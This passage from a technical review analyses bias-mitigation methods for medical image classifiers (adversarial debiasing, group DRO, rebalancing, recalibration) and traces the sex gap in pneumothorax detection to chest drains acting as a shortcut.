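Jones and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the link with separability. The method compares dataset-attribute pairs two at a time and counts an agreement when removal did better, relative to ordinary training, on the one with higher separability. Tau is agreements minus disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons. Eleven pairs allow 55 comparisons, so if there are no ties, the numbers of agreements and disagreements can be calculated from tau.

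| Method and group | Kendall's tau | Agreements and disagreements | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial, unaffected group | 0.600 | 44 and 11 | 0.010 |
| Plain adversarial, affected group | 0.564 | 43 and 12 | 0.017 |
| Class-conditional, unaffected group | 0.673 | 46 and 9 | 0.003 |
| Class-conditional, affected group | 0.600 | 44 and 11 | 0.010 |

All four are statistically significant, but they do not show that separability is the cause. As in the 2023 experiment, the six most separable pairs are all chest X-rays. Suppose removal works better on chest X-rays for some unrelated reason, and separability makes no difference among the X-ray pairs or among the others. All 30 comparisons between an X-ray pair and another pair would then agree, and the remaining 25 would split about evenly. Tau would be about 0.55, only slightly below the measured values for the plain method.

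Unrelated explanations are plausible. The X-ray collections are far larger, and adversarial training may need a lot of data to work properly. The p-values are also calculated as if the eleven pairs were independent, although six of them use images from just two collections.

Tuning is another possible explanation. Jones and colleagues chose one set of settings for all the datasets, with the adversarial term weighted at 1.0 for the plain method and 0.05 for the class-conditional one. To avoid selecting runs in which the network had ignored the adversary, they required the adversary to do no better than always guessing the larger group. A weight that suits 200,000 X-rays may severely hurt performance on 420 retinal photographs. NH-Fair, which searched for settings separately on each dataset, found much smaller losses for LAFTR, whose AUC on the HAM10000 skin images was 1.6 points below that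 of ordinary training. LAFTR is a different adversarial method, and NH-Fair used a different measure of success, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a later summary, Jones and Glocker call the evidence that separability matters substantial, and the evidence that the kind of bias matters initial. The evidence on the kind of bias is arguably stronger, because the researchers changed the injected bias while keeping the images, groups and network the same, so little else could have caused the difference. When they moved from low to high separability, they also changed the kind of image, the disease and the amount of data. However, they tested only the link with separability for statistical significance, and the three injected biases may differ in strength as well as in kind.

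### The recommendations of 2024

These results are hard to reconcile with the remedies that Jones and colleagues had listed in *No Fair Lunch*. The preprint also noted that adversarial methods had shown promise against prevalence disparities on benchmark datasets.

| Disparity | Advice in 2024 | Effect of removal in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Removal is one of the suitable remedies | Little benefit |
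| Presentation | Possibly no suitable method; collect or generate better data | Helped the affected group when separability was high |
| Annotation | Relabel, or make strong assumptions about the errors | Little benefit |

The advice is consistent with the results only on annotation. The 2025 paper does not discuss the conflict, although four of its five authors also worked on *No Fair Lunch*.

The conflict extends to CIFAR-10S, where *No Fair Lunch* suggested that adversarial debiasing failed because of a hidden presentation disparity. A simple classifier could tell colour from greyscale almost perfectly using an ordinary network's features, so CIFAR-10S has both a presentation disparity and high separability. In the 2025 experiment, removing group information helped under exactly those conditions.

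The skewed mix of classes in CIFAR-10S is at least as likely a cause. A simpler task, telling the five mostly coloured classes from the five mostly greyscale ones, shows why. The mostly coloured classes make up 95% of the colour pictures in the training set and 5% of the greyscale ones. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, if a classifier had equal positive rates on the two groups of pictures, its training error rates on them would add up to at least 90 percentage points. A network cannot come near equal positive rates without losing much of its information about the objects.

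Yet the method worked on the coloured digits, where the link between colour and class is even stronger. Each digit had its own colour in the training set, so features with no information about colour would have contained almost none about the digit. The method must therefore have worked only because it left some colour information in the features. This was possible because shape and colour are easier to separate in a plain digit than in a photograph.

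### When hiding the group hides the disease

Under a prevalence disparity, a classifier that used X_Z but not X_A would do better on unbiased data, as in the example where the error rate in group B fell from 20% to 12%. But plain adversarial training also penalises the signs of disease, because they help the adversary predict the group.

For exact removal, the consequence is drastic. Suppose that a feature depends only on the signs of disease, and that it takes a certain value in a share s of sick people and a share h of healthy people. With 20% of group A and 10% of group B sick, the value occurs in both groups equally often only if

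0.2s + 0.8h = 0.1s + 0.9h

which simplifies to s = h. The value must be as common among the healthy as among the sick. The same holds for every value of the feature and for any two different base rates, so the feature contains no information about the disease at all. Under a pure prevalence disparity, features that depend only on X_Z and reveal nothing about the group are useless for diagnosis.

A network can avoid this by using the group internally. In the example, 24% of group A and 17% of group B have the sign. If the network ignored the sign in 7 of every 24 people in group A who have it, the rates would match and some diagnostic information would remain. This is levelling down, since group A loses accuracy and group B gains nothing. It works only if the network can tell who belongs to group A, which might be one reason removal did less damage where separability was high.

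There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. One is the weight on the adversarial term, λ in the earlier formula. If the two groups are equally large, the sign contains about 40 times as much information about the disease as about the group, so a network choosing whether to keep the sign would keep it unless λ was above 40. Jones and colleagues set λ to 1. At that weight, the network could in principle suppress marks of sex or age and leave the signs of disease almost untouched.

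The class-conditional results are the other reason. When groups differ only in disease prevalence, the class-conditional method does not push the model to suppress the disease sign. If lost disease signs were the main problem, this method should have done clearly better than the plain one under prevalence disparities, but it showed the same trends. Part of the failure therefore probably comes from how adversarial training behaves in practice, and better tuning might reduce it.

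The annotation results support the same conclusion. Suppose the two groups are equally large and half of the sick people in one group are labeled "healthy". A plainly sick person then has a 50% chance of a positive label in that group and a 100% chance in the other. A network that cannot tell the groups apart would estimate 75% for both and would find the sick in both. The plain adversary also should not push the network to suppress the signs of disease. In theory, this is the easiest of the three cases for removing group information, but removal brought little benefit in the experiment. Jones and colleagues do not report checking whether a new classifier could still recover the group from the supposedly fair features, as one often could on CIFAR-10S.

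### Do the injected biases resemble real ones?

The one success depends heavily on how the researchers created the presentation disparity. They blurred only images of sick people in the affected group, so blur indicated both disease and group membership. An ordinary network can learn that a blurred image means disease, but that rule is useless on the test images, which have no added blur. Half of the affected group's sick people are also missing from the sharp training images, so the network will underestimate disease in that group, just as it does under a prevalence disparity.

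Adversarial training can suppress the blur because the blur reveals the group. The network must then classify the blurred images by their signs of disease, which would make those images useful for training again. Separability would matter because a network that recognises the group can apply the lower estimate to that group alone, which leaves more harm to undo. This explanation fits both conditions for success, but the experiment did not test it.

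Few of the medical examples work like this. When denser breast tissue hides a tumour, the tumour's sign is weaker, and there is no separate mark to suppress. As in the earlier presentation example, no training method can make up for the missing evidence. A closer match would be a hospital that scanned only its sickest patients from one district on an old machine. The success of removal here therefore does not refute the doubt that *No Fair Lunch* expressed about presentation disparities in general.

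The other injections produce biases of very different strength across datasets, because disease is much more common in some than in others. Removing half of the sick patients lowers the disease rate from about 94% to 89% among older patients in CheXpert, but from about 67% to 51% among women in MIMIC-CXR. Mislabelling half of the sick patients makes nearly half of the labels wrong for older patients in CheXpert, but only about 6% for women in the skin images of HAM10000. Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random.

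The test images may also be biased. In their 2023 paper, Jones and colleagues warned that some of these datasets may already contain under-diagnosis and other biases, though they expected these to be smaller than the errors they had injected. If the groups differ naturally in the original data, an ordinary network scores better on the supposedly unbiased test by using that difference, and removing group information looks worse than it would on truly unbiased data.

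Jones and colleagues acknowledge that artificial datasets and injected biases are unlikely to reproduce the complexity of real datasets and biases. Using real biases is difficult because a fair test needs biased training data and an unbiased test set for the same task. Researchers rarely know all the biases in a dataset, and anyone who had enough unbiased data could train on it. One solution may be a test set that is too small for training but has much better labels or known shortcuts, since a few hundred images are far easier to check than a few hundred thousand.

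## Rebalancing on two chest X-ray datasets

Rebalancing has as uneven a record as adversarial debiasing. In the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, classifiers had to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any finding. The researchers grouped patients by race, sex and label, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. Group DRO raised this accuracy from 41.7% under ordinary training to 74.7% on CheXpert, but lowered it from 68.6% to 67.4% on MIMIC-CXR.

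The methods had no access to race or sex in these runs. Without that information, group DRO treats each label as a group, so it balances the classes. It therefore had a much larger imbalance to correct in CheXpert, where only about 10% of the images have no finding, than in MIMIC-CXR, where the classes split roughly 60 to 40.

### A moved threshold

The benchmark also reports balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the accuracies in the two classes. Readers can estimate the accuracy in each class from balanced accuracy, overall accuracy and each class's share of the data.

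| Dataset and training | Accuracy, rarer class | Accuracy, commoner class | Worst group | Overall accuracy | AUC (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ordinary | about 47% | about 93% | 41.7% | 88.6% | 85.4 |
| CheXpert, group DRO | about 79% | about 79% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 86.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR, ordinary | about 77% | about 80% | 68.6% | 78.3% | 85.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, group DRO | about 78% | about 78% | 67.4% | 77.9% | 85.2 |

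On CheXpert, lowering the decision threshold would have much the same effect as rebalancing. If an ordinary classifier correctly gives an X-ray a 10% chance of having no finding, the odds are 1 to 9. Training with equal weight on both classes multiplies those odds by 9, the ratio of the class sizes, which raises the estimate to 50%. A hospital could get the same decisions from the ordinary classifier by lowering its threshold for "no finding" from 50% to 10%. On MIMIC-CXR, the odds change only by a factor of 1.5, so the threshold for the rarer class would fall from 50% to 40%.

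Other results fit this explanation. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, hardly changed on CheXpert. The average error in the classifier's predicted probabilities rose from 5.0 to 21.3 points, as expected if they described a hypothetical population in which half of the patients had no finding. Simpler ways of balancing the classes did about as well as group DRO. Resampling reached 74.3%, and retraining only the last layer on balanced batches reached 74.6%. Ordinary training with a lower threshold, which the benchmark did not include, would probably have achieved most of the gain.

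Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy on CheXpert but wrongly clears far more patients who have a finding. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 have no finding. The ordinary classifier recognises roughly 47 of them and wrongly clears about 60 of the 900 others. Group DRO recognises 79 but wrongly clears about 190, so it under-diagnoses about three times as many patients by the definition in the 2021 study of under-diagnosis. Precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, fell from 42.3% to 28.6% for the class where it was lowest. Yang and colleagues found more widely that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision and less reliable probabilities.

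On MIMIC-CXR, the worst group's accuracy was at least eight points below the average for either class, so much of the problem must have come from differences between people with the same label, which balancing the classes cannot correct. When the researchers gave group DRO the patients' race and sex, it raised worst-group accuracy on MIMIC-CXR from 68.9% to 74.4%. On CheXpert it reached 74.5%, no better than without that information. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. Even so, the contrast between the two datasets depends heavily on which patient information the method used.

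### Twelve datasets and four types of shift

The two X-ray datasets belong to a benchmark that compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets: six of photographs, two of general text and four from medicine. The researchers ran 16 random tuning trials for each method on each dataset, then repeated the best settings with three random starting points. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

They describe an image x as a combination of the class's core features and an attribute a. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of label y is then

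P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the legitimate evidence, the second is how the attribute changes the prediction, and the third is how common the label is. Yang and colleagues distinguished four ways training data can differ from test data and classified each dataset by the dominant one. They then tested whether balancing helped when training the feature extractor or only when training the last layer. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

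| Type of shift | Definition | Balancing the extractor | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | In training only, the attribute helps to predict the label even when the core features are known | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | In training only, one group is much rarer than another among images with the same label and core features | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | In training only, one label is much rarer than another | −0.2 | +11.9 |
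| Attribute generalisation | The test data include groups that are absent from the training data | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Their formula gives one possible reason for the zero under attribute imbalance. If a group is rare but equally rare with every label, the second factor is 1 and the attribute does not affect the ideal prediction. The network can still do worse on a rare group because it has too few examples to learn the group's features, but a new last layer would not help with that. A simpler explanation is that the balancing was probably by class and did not involve the attribute, since the researchers report results with groups unknown unless they state otherwise.

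Balancing classes may not be enough when a dataset contains a spurious correlation. On CelebA, reweighting by hair colour gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, while reweighting by both sex and hair colour gave 89.7%. The most extreme case is CXRMultisite, which mixes the two X-ray collections so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of those without it come from CheXpert. Ordinary training produced a classifier that never diagnosed pneumonia, with a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Group DRO without hospital labels raised balanced accuracy to 90.4%, but worst-group accuracy stayed at 0.0% because the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital.

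Model selection also mattered on the class-imbalanced data. On CheXpert, when training stopped at the point with the best overall accuracy on validation images, worst-group accuracy averaged 30.9 points lower across methods than at the best possible stopping point. Selecting by the accuracy of the worse class reduced this gap to 0.4 points and required no group labels. On MIMIC-CXR, the gaps were 5.1 and 0.9 points, respectively.

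### Where the statistical and causal categories cross

All three causal disparities meet the training half of the definition of spurious correlation, although prevalence disparity looks like the closest match because the group predicts the label in both. In each of the earlier numerical cases, group A makes up two thirds of the people who have both the visible sign and a positive label, but a smaller share of everyone with the sign (59% in the prevalence case, 60% in the presentation case and 50% in the annotation case). The statistical category therefore covers three problems that need different remedies.

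The other three types of shift have no counterpart among the causal disparities. A dataset in which 90% of patients are ill, or 90% are white, is unbiased by the causal definition as long as group membership adds no predictive information beyond the core features. So the largest average gain in the benchmark came from correcting something that Jones and colleagues would not count as a bias between groups.

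Classifying a dataset by its dominant type of bias can also hide a weaker one. Yang and colleagues list only attribute imbalance for MIMIC-CXR, but group and label are more closely associated there than in CheXpert. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association is 0.15 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.03 in CheXpert and 0.31 in CelebA. This association may be why balancing with known groups helped on MIMIC-CXR.

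### When balancing works, and when it creates a new link

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions under which rebalancing removes a shortcut. They studied joint balancing, which gives every image with label y from group a the weight

P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a)

Like balancing all four cells of CelebA, this makes label and group independent in the training mix. Joint balancing leads to the right classifier if two conditions hold:

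- Among people with the same label, the core features are distributed in the same way in every group.
- Among people in the same group, the rest of the image is unrelated to the label and the core features.

The first condition holds in the earlier prevalence case but fails in the presentation and annotation cases. This supports Jones and colleagues' advice to rebalance when prevalence is the problem. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so rebalancing may still help when one fails.

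Schrouff and colleagues tested the second condition by training classifiers to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with a strip of coloured noise at the top of each image. When the colour depended only on the group, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. When they added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, and balanced only for the noise, worst-group accuracy was 55.5%. In a third version, one colour appeared only in images with one particular label from one particular group. That colour still revealed the label after balancing, and worst-group accuracy was 0.0%.

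Balancing can even create a link that was not there before. This happens when the image causes the label, as when a radiologist labels by eye. Suppose that two radiologists each label 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a certain sign. The cautious one puts a red marker on every image, and gives a positive label to 90% of images with the sign and 50% of those without it. The strict one uses a blue marker, and the shares are 50% and 10%. The causal diagram is

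sign → label ← radiologist → marker

The sign and the marker are unrelated, but both are linked to the label. Joint balancing of label and marker has these effects:

| | Red, before | Blue, before | Red, after | Blue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a positive label | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Images with the sign | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of a positive label with the sign | 90% | 50% | 79% | 70% |

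Balancing has made the sign more common among images with blue markers. The sign and the radiologist both affect the label, so choosing images by their label creates a correlation between the sign and the radiologist. The marker is a weaker shortcut than before, but it still helps predict the label.

The new link matters most to a developer who both balances the data and trains the model to remove information about the marker from its features. On the original data, this training would leave the sign alone, because the sign reveals nothing about the marker. Balancing links the two, so the training would also suppress the sign. Schrouff and colleagues saw this conflict in an experiment with product reviews, where a review's text causes readers to rate it as helpful. A penalty on differences between groups worked better on the original data than on the balanced data.

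On CelebA, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%. The researchers suspect that hair colour is also linked to another attribute they did not balance.

### Skin lesions

The CheXpert gain came mostly from the threshold, but rebalancing can also improve how a classifier ranks patients. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tested this on Fitzpatrick17k in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*. In their training data, malignant lesions appear in 15.4% of images of the lightest of six skin types and 9.6% of images of the darkest. Non-neoplastic conditions, which are not growths, account for 69.6% and 83.5% respectively. The table gives the AUC for recognising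 each kind of lesion in the two lightest and the two darkest skin types.

| Training | Malignant, light | Malignant, dark | Non-neoplastic, light | Non-neoplastic, dark | Average of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.878 | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| Reweighting | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 0.803 |
| Group DRO | 0.868 | 0.848 | 0.788 | 0.825 | 0.800 |
| Group DRO, adjusted for group size | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.780 |
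| Adversarial debiasing | 0.857 | 0.758 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.787 |

Reweighting closed most of the gap between light and dark skin for malignant lesions without making the classifier worse on light skin. Group DRO with the size adjustment improved performance on dark skin more, but it closed the gap for non-neoplastic conditions almost entirely by making the classifier worse on light skin.

Adversarial debiasing did the most damage where help was most needed, but on ISIC, another collection of skin lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 73.0%. Bandages were the shortcut in ISIC because the training set had 4,890 benign lesions with a bandage but only 100 malignant lesions with one. Kumar and colleagues trained the adversarial network with extra copies of the rare group, so rebalancing may explain some of the improvement.

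On ISIC, high loss was also an unreliable way to find the group that needs help. Plain group DRO soon gave more weight to the images without bandages because the rare group's loss fell early in training. It still reached 76.0%, and adding the size adjustment shifted the weight to the rare group and raised the result to 78.6%. Another method looked for neglected patients among the images that an ordinary classifier got wrong, but fewer than 3% of the images it selected belonged to the rare group, since an image can be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to bias.

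### Does the share of each group matter?

Collecting more images from a neglected group is a different remedy from breaking the group's link with a label. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied the first remedy in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They trained a network on a random part of a dataset, then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

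On MIMIC-CXR, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the new set contained only older patients or none. On the HAM10000 skin images, the classifier was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the new set had none from that source. Three commonly suspected factors did not predict which groups would benefit. These were the group's rarity in the original training data, the network's poor performance on it, and an uneven distribution of its labels.

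A better predictor was how far apart the network places two groups with the same label. Alloula and colleagues measure this by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' features fall in any given region. If it is at most ε for both labels, then for two last layers trained on different mixes, their theorem states

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

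As stated, the theorem needs another condition, such as the label being equally common in both groups. The bound also holds for balanced accuracy, which the researchers used to report their main results. To see why it can otherwise fail, suppose that 90% of group A and 10% of group B have a positive label, and the features contain no information, so ε is 0. A last layer trained only on A always predicts a positive label, and one trained only on B always predicts a negative one. On a test with equal numbers from both groups, both layers have 50% accuracy overall, but accuracy in group A is 90% with the first and 10% with the second.

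In the experiments, groups that were further apart in the features depended more on their share of the training data, including when the researchers trained whole networks from scratch. There is also weak evidence that the separation helps cause this dependence. A penalty that reduced the separation by about 13% also reduced the effect of the group's share, although that effect was already very small.

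The measure can help developers decide which images to collect. In two large pretrained radiology models, features differed more by X-ray view and imaging procedure than by race or sex. Balancing the new training images by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by race or sex had little effect.

This is consistent with the 5.5-point gain on MIMIC-CXR when group DRO was given each patient's race and sex. Alloula and colleagues changed how many images came from each group. Group DRO also changed the weight of positive and negative labels within each group, which can weaken a link between group and label. The tasks differed too. A hospital could therefore find that adding more X-rays of women doesn't help, but reweighting its existing X-rays by sex and diagnosis does.

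## Chest drains and the sex gap in X-ray diagnosis

Classifiers that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays often do better for one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. This gap was known by 2020. A likely cause, identified in 2024, is that the classifiers were partly recognising chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, and men and women differed in how often they had one. Most mitigation methods require developers to choose which groups to protect, and the obvious choice here, sex, does not address that cause.

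### Anatomy and the share of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained classifiers for 14 chest diseases on ChestX-ray14, varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. The classifiers performed worse on each sex when the training data excluded it. When a sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with an equal split. Raising its share above half brought no significant gain. The researchers therefore recommended balanced datasets.

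Balancing the training data by sex did not remove every gap. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues trained classifiers on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women and compared results for six diseases that appear in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They used one image per patient because a few patients had more than a hundred. For pneumothorax, the classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 did better for men at every mix, even when trained only on women, while on CheXpert the pattern was reversed.

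One suspected cause was anatomy, since breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths off every image to remove the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. They also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, and found a large gap only when they tested on ChestX-ray14, whichever collection they had trained on. Anatomy can't easily explain a gap that depends on where the test images come from. Weng and colleagues concluded that something about the datasets was responsible, but they did not know what.

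### The drain as a shortcut

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) had already provided part of the answer. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a ChestX-ray14 classifier and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set were in patients with a drain.

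This shortcut is dangerous because a patient with a drain is already being treated. The classifier did worst on untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance also fell on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert when the researchers excluded images with drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found the same weakness in more recent models trained on images paired with text, all but one of which did better on pneumothorax images with drains.

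In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) connected the drains to the sex gap using slice discovery, which searches for groups of images on which a classifier does unusually badly. Their version compresses the classifier's features to 128 numbers per image, clusters similar images, and ranks the clusters by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. The results pointed to drains, and in both datasets the classifiers gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with a drain, for men and women with and without the disease.

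The researchers then compared how often each sex had a drain:

| Dataset and patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap changes direction. A classifier that looks only for a drain has an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of people with and without a pneumothorax who have a drain. On CheXpert that gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because a larger share of men without a pneumothorax have a drain, which causes false positives. On ChestX-ray14, a larger share of men with a pneumothorax have a drain, so the classifier should do better on men, provided that drains are about equally common in men and women without a pneumothorax. Both predictions match what Weng and colleagues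 found. Adding women to the training data would not help, because drains would still be linked to pneumothorax.

Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert by making drains equally common among the men and women in the test set. The difference in AUC between the sexes was significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1).

This is good evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. A non-significant difference does not rule out a real one, especially when only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels. The test also covered the dataset where the gap was smaller. The researchers could not repeat it on ChestX-ray14 because they had drain labels there only for patients with a pneumothorax. The labels are also uncertain, since many came from non-experts and the share of drains they give for ChestX-ray14 is far below the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and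 colleagues counted.

The evidence on a second shortcut, ECG wires, is weaker. When studying atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Olesen and colleagues noticed wires in many images and labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients with the disease, wires appeared in 99% of the images in the best cluster and 50% in the worst. Among patients without it, they appeared in 10% and 95%. The classifier evidently treated wires as a sign of atelectasis. But the researchers did not balance a test set for wires, so their role in the sex gap for this disease remains a hypothesis.

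### The same situation in four datasets

If drains cause a gap between the sexes, developers could rebalance by sex or by drain. To compare these options, Alloula and colleagues built four datasets in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, each with a label, a shortcut and a second attribute that stands in for sex.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit |
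| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex | Smiling |
| Civil Comments (text) | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the training data, the shortcut matches the label for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. In CheXpert, for example, they match when an X-ray shows both a pacemaker and fluid, or neither. A classifier that relied only on the shortcut would be 15 points more accurate for the first group on data with the same match rates. In an unbiased test, it would be right half the time for both groups.

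Ordinary training came fairly close to this on CheXpert. On biased validation images, accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes. On the unbiased test, overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 65.9%, and the gap between the sexes narrowed to 5.2 points. A developer who saw only the validation results would probably try to balance the sexes.

Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models to test group DRO, resampling, separate heads and class-conditional adversarial debiasing, each with many ways of dividing the data into groups. The table gives average results for group DRO and resampling on the unbiased tests across all four datasets. Accuracy is for the worse-off of the two groups defined by the second attribute, and the gap is between those groups.

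| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the shortcut and the label halved the gap, although these groups ignore the attribute the gap was measured on. It also raised overall AUC, by more than 0.07 in the best case. Grouping by the second attribute lowered AUC in 10 of 16 experiments (four methods on four datasets) and made no difference in four others. The paper does not account for the remaining two.

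It is less clear that grouping by the second attribute is itself harmful. Each of its two groups already makes up half of the training data, so resampling by it doesn't change the mix. Random groups did just as badly, and the differences from ordinary training in the table are smaller than the variation between runs. Alloula and colleagues also tuned the general training settings on ordinary training and reused them for the other methods, which may explain some of the losses. The safer conclusion is that grouping by sex doesn't help when the shortcut is something else.

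The averages also depend heavily on the digits, which account for about three quarters of the 6.4-point average. Ordinary training had a gap of 19.4 points on the unbiased test for the digits, compared with less than one point for CelebA and for the comments.

The best grouping also depends on the method. Separate heads and adversarial debiasing did best with groups defined by the shortcut alone. On CheXpert, AUC rose by 0.07 when the model used separate heads for patients with and without a pacemaker. Resampling needs groups defined by both the shortcut and the label, as in the earlier blond hair example.

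### Rebalancing eight cells

The label, the shortcut and the second attribute each have two values, which makes eight cells. In an unbiased mix, each cell holds 12.5% of the data. The table shows the actual shares. Group 1 is the one with the 95% match, and each row covers two cells of equal size, one for each label.

| Cell | Training data | Balanced by shortcut and label | Balanced by all three |
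|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, shortcut matches | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| Group 1, shortcut does not match | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| Group 2, shortcut matches | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| Group 2, shortcut does not match | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |

To balance by shortcut and label, we make each of their four combinations 25% of the data. Each matching combination starts at 23.75% + 20% = 43.75%, so we multiply its cells by 4/7. Each non-matching combination starts at 1.25% + 5% = 6.25%, so we multiply its cells by 4.

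Alloula and colleagues measure how far each mix is from the unbiased one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If p is a cell's share of the mix, then

divergence = Σ (1/8) · ln((1/8) / p)

Since each row of the table covers two cells, its logarithm has a weight of 1/4. For the training data and for the mix balanced by shortcut and label, this gives

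before: ¼ (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527

after: ¼ (−0.082 + 0.916 + 0.090 − 0.470) = 0.113

Balancing by the second attribute, with or without the label, leaves the divergence at 0.527. Balancing by all three brings it to zero. (The paper's notation reverses the two distributions, which would give 0.344 before and 0.098 after, but its printed values match the ones calculated here.) The largest term, 2.303, comes from the people in group 1 for whom the shortcut fails. Their cells hold only 1.25% of the data, so a network has very few examples of them to learn from.

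The remaining 0.113 means that, after balancing by shortcut and label, the shortcut still matches the label for 73% of group 1 but only 36% of group 2. A network that can tell the groups apart could use the shortcut for one and its reverse for the other. Half of each group still has a positive label, so the second attribute is correlated with the label only among people with the same value of the shortcut. For example, among patients with a pacemaker, sex would now help to predict fluid around the lungs. Alloula and colleagues describe what remains as a correlation between the second attribute and the label, without that qualification.

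For group DRO and resampling, the divergence correlated strongly with AUC on the unbiased tests, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. However, the divergences of the 15 groupings are clustered, with six staying at 0.527, eight falling between 0.11 and 0.19, and one reaching zero. The correlation therefore mainly shows that groupings that break the shortcut do better than those that don't, and it is weak evidence that small differences in divergence matter.

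Precise annotations were not essential. When half of the shortcut-and-label annotations were wrong, worst-group accuracy was still 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training. The pattern also held on digits with a weaker shortcut, which matched the label for 85% of one group and 70% of the other.

### Correcting for the drain directly

If developers know which patients have a drain, they can also treat the shortcut as a problem of probabilities, much like the moved threshold on CheXpert. Kina and Petersen (2026) do this in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They selected training X-rays so that 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the other patients. If half the patients have a pneumothorax, an X-ray with no other clues then has a 75% chance of showing one when there is a drain and a 25% chance when there isn't.

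Their correction recalibrates the two groups separately, as if the disease were equally common in both. In the simplest case, this divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for patients without one. Both estimates above become 50%, and the ranking then depends on how the lungs look.

On CheXpert, a network trained the ordinary way had an AUC of 0.995 when every sick patient had a drain and no healthy patient did. When every healthy patient had a drain and no sick patient did, the AUC was 0.23, far worse than chance, because the network usually scored the healthy patients higher. Recalibration brought both figures to 0.73. The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease, but its final scores obscured them. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reached a combined score of only 0.56, compared with 0.73 for recalibration.

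The test set had only 100 images, and the correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen measured performance by drain and disease but not by sex, so it is still unknown whether recalibration also closes the sex gap.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

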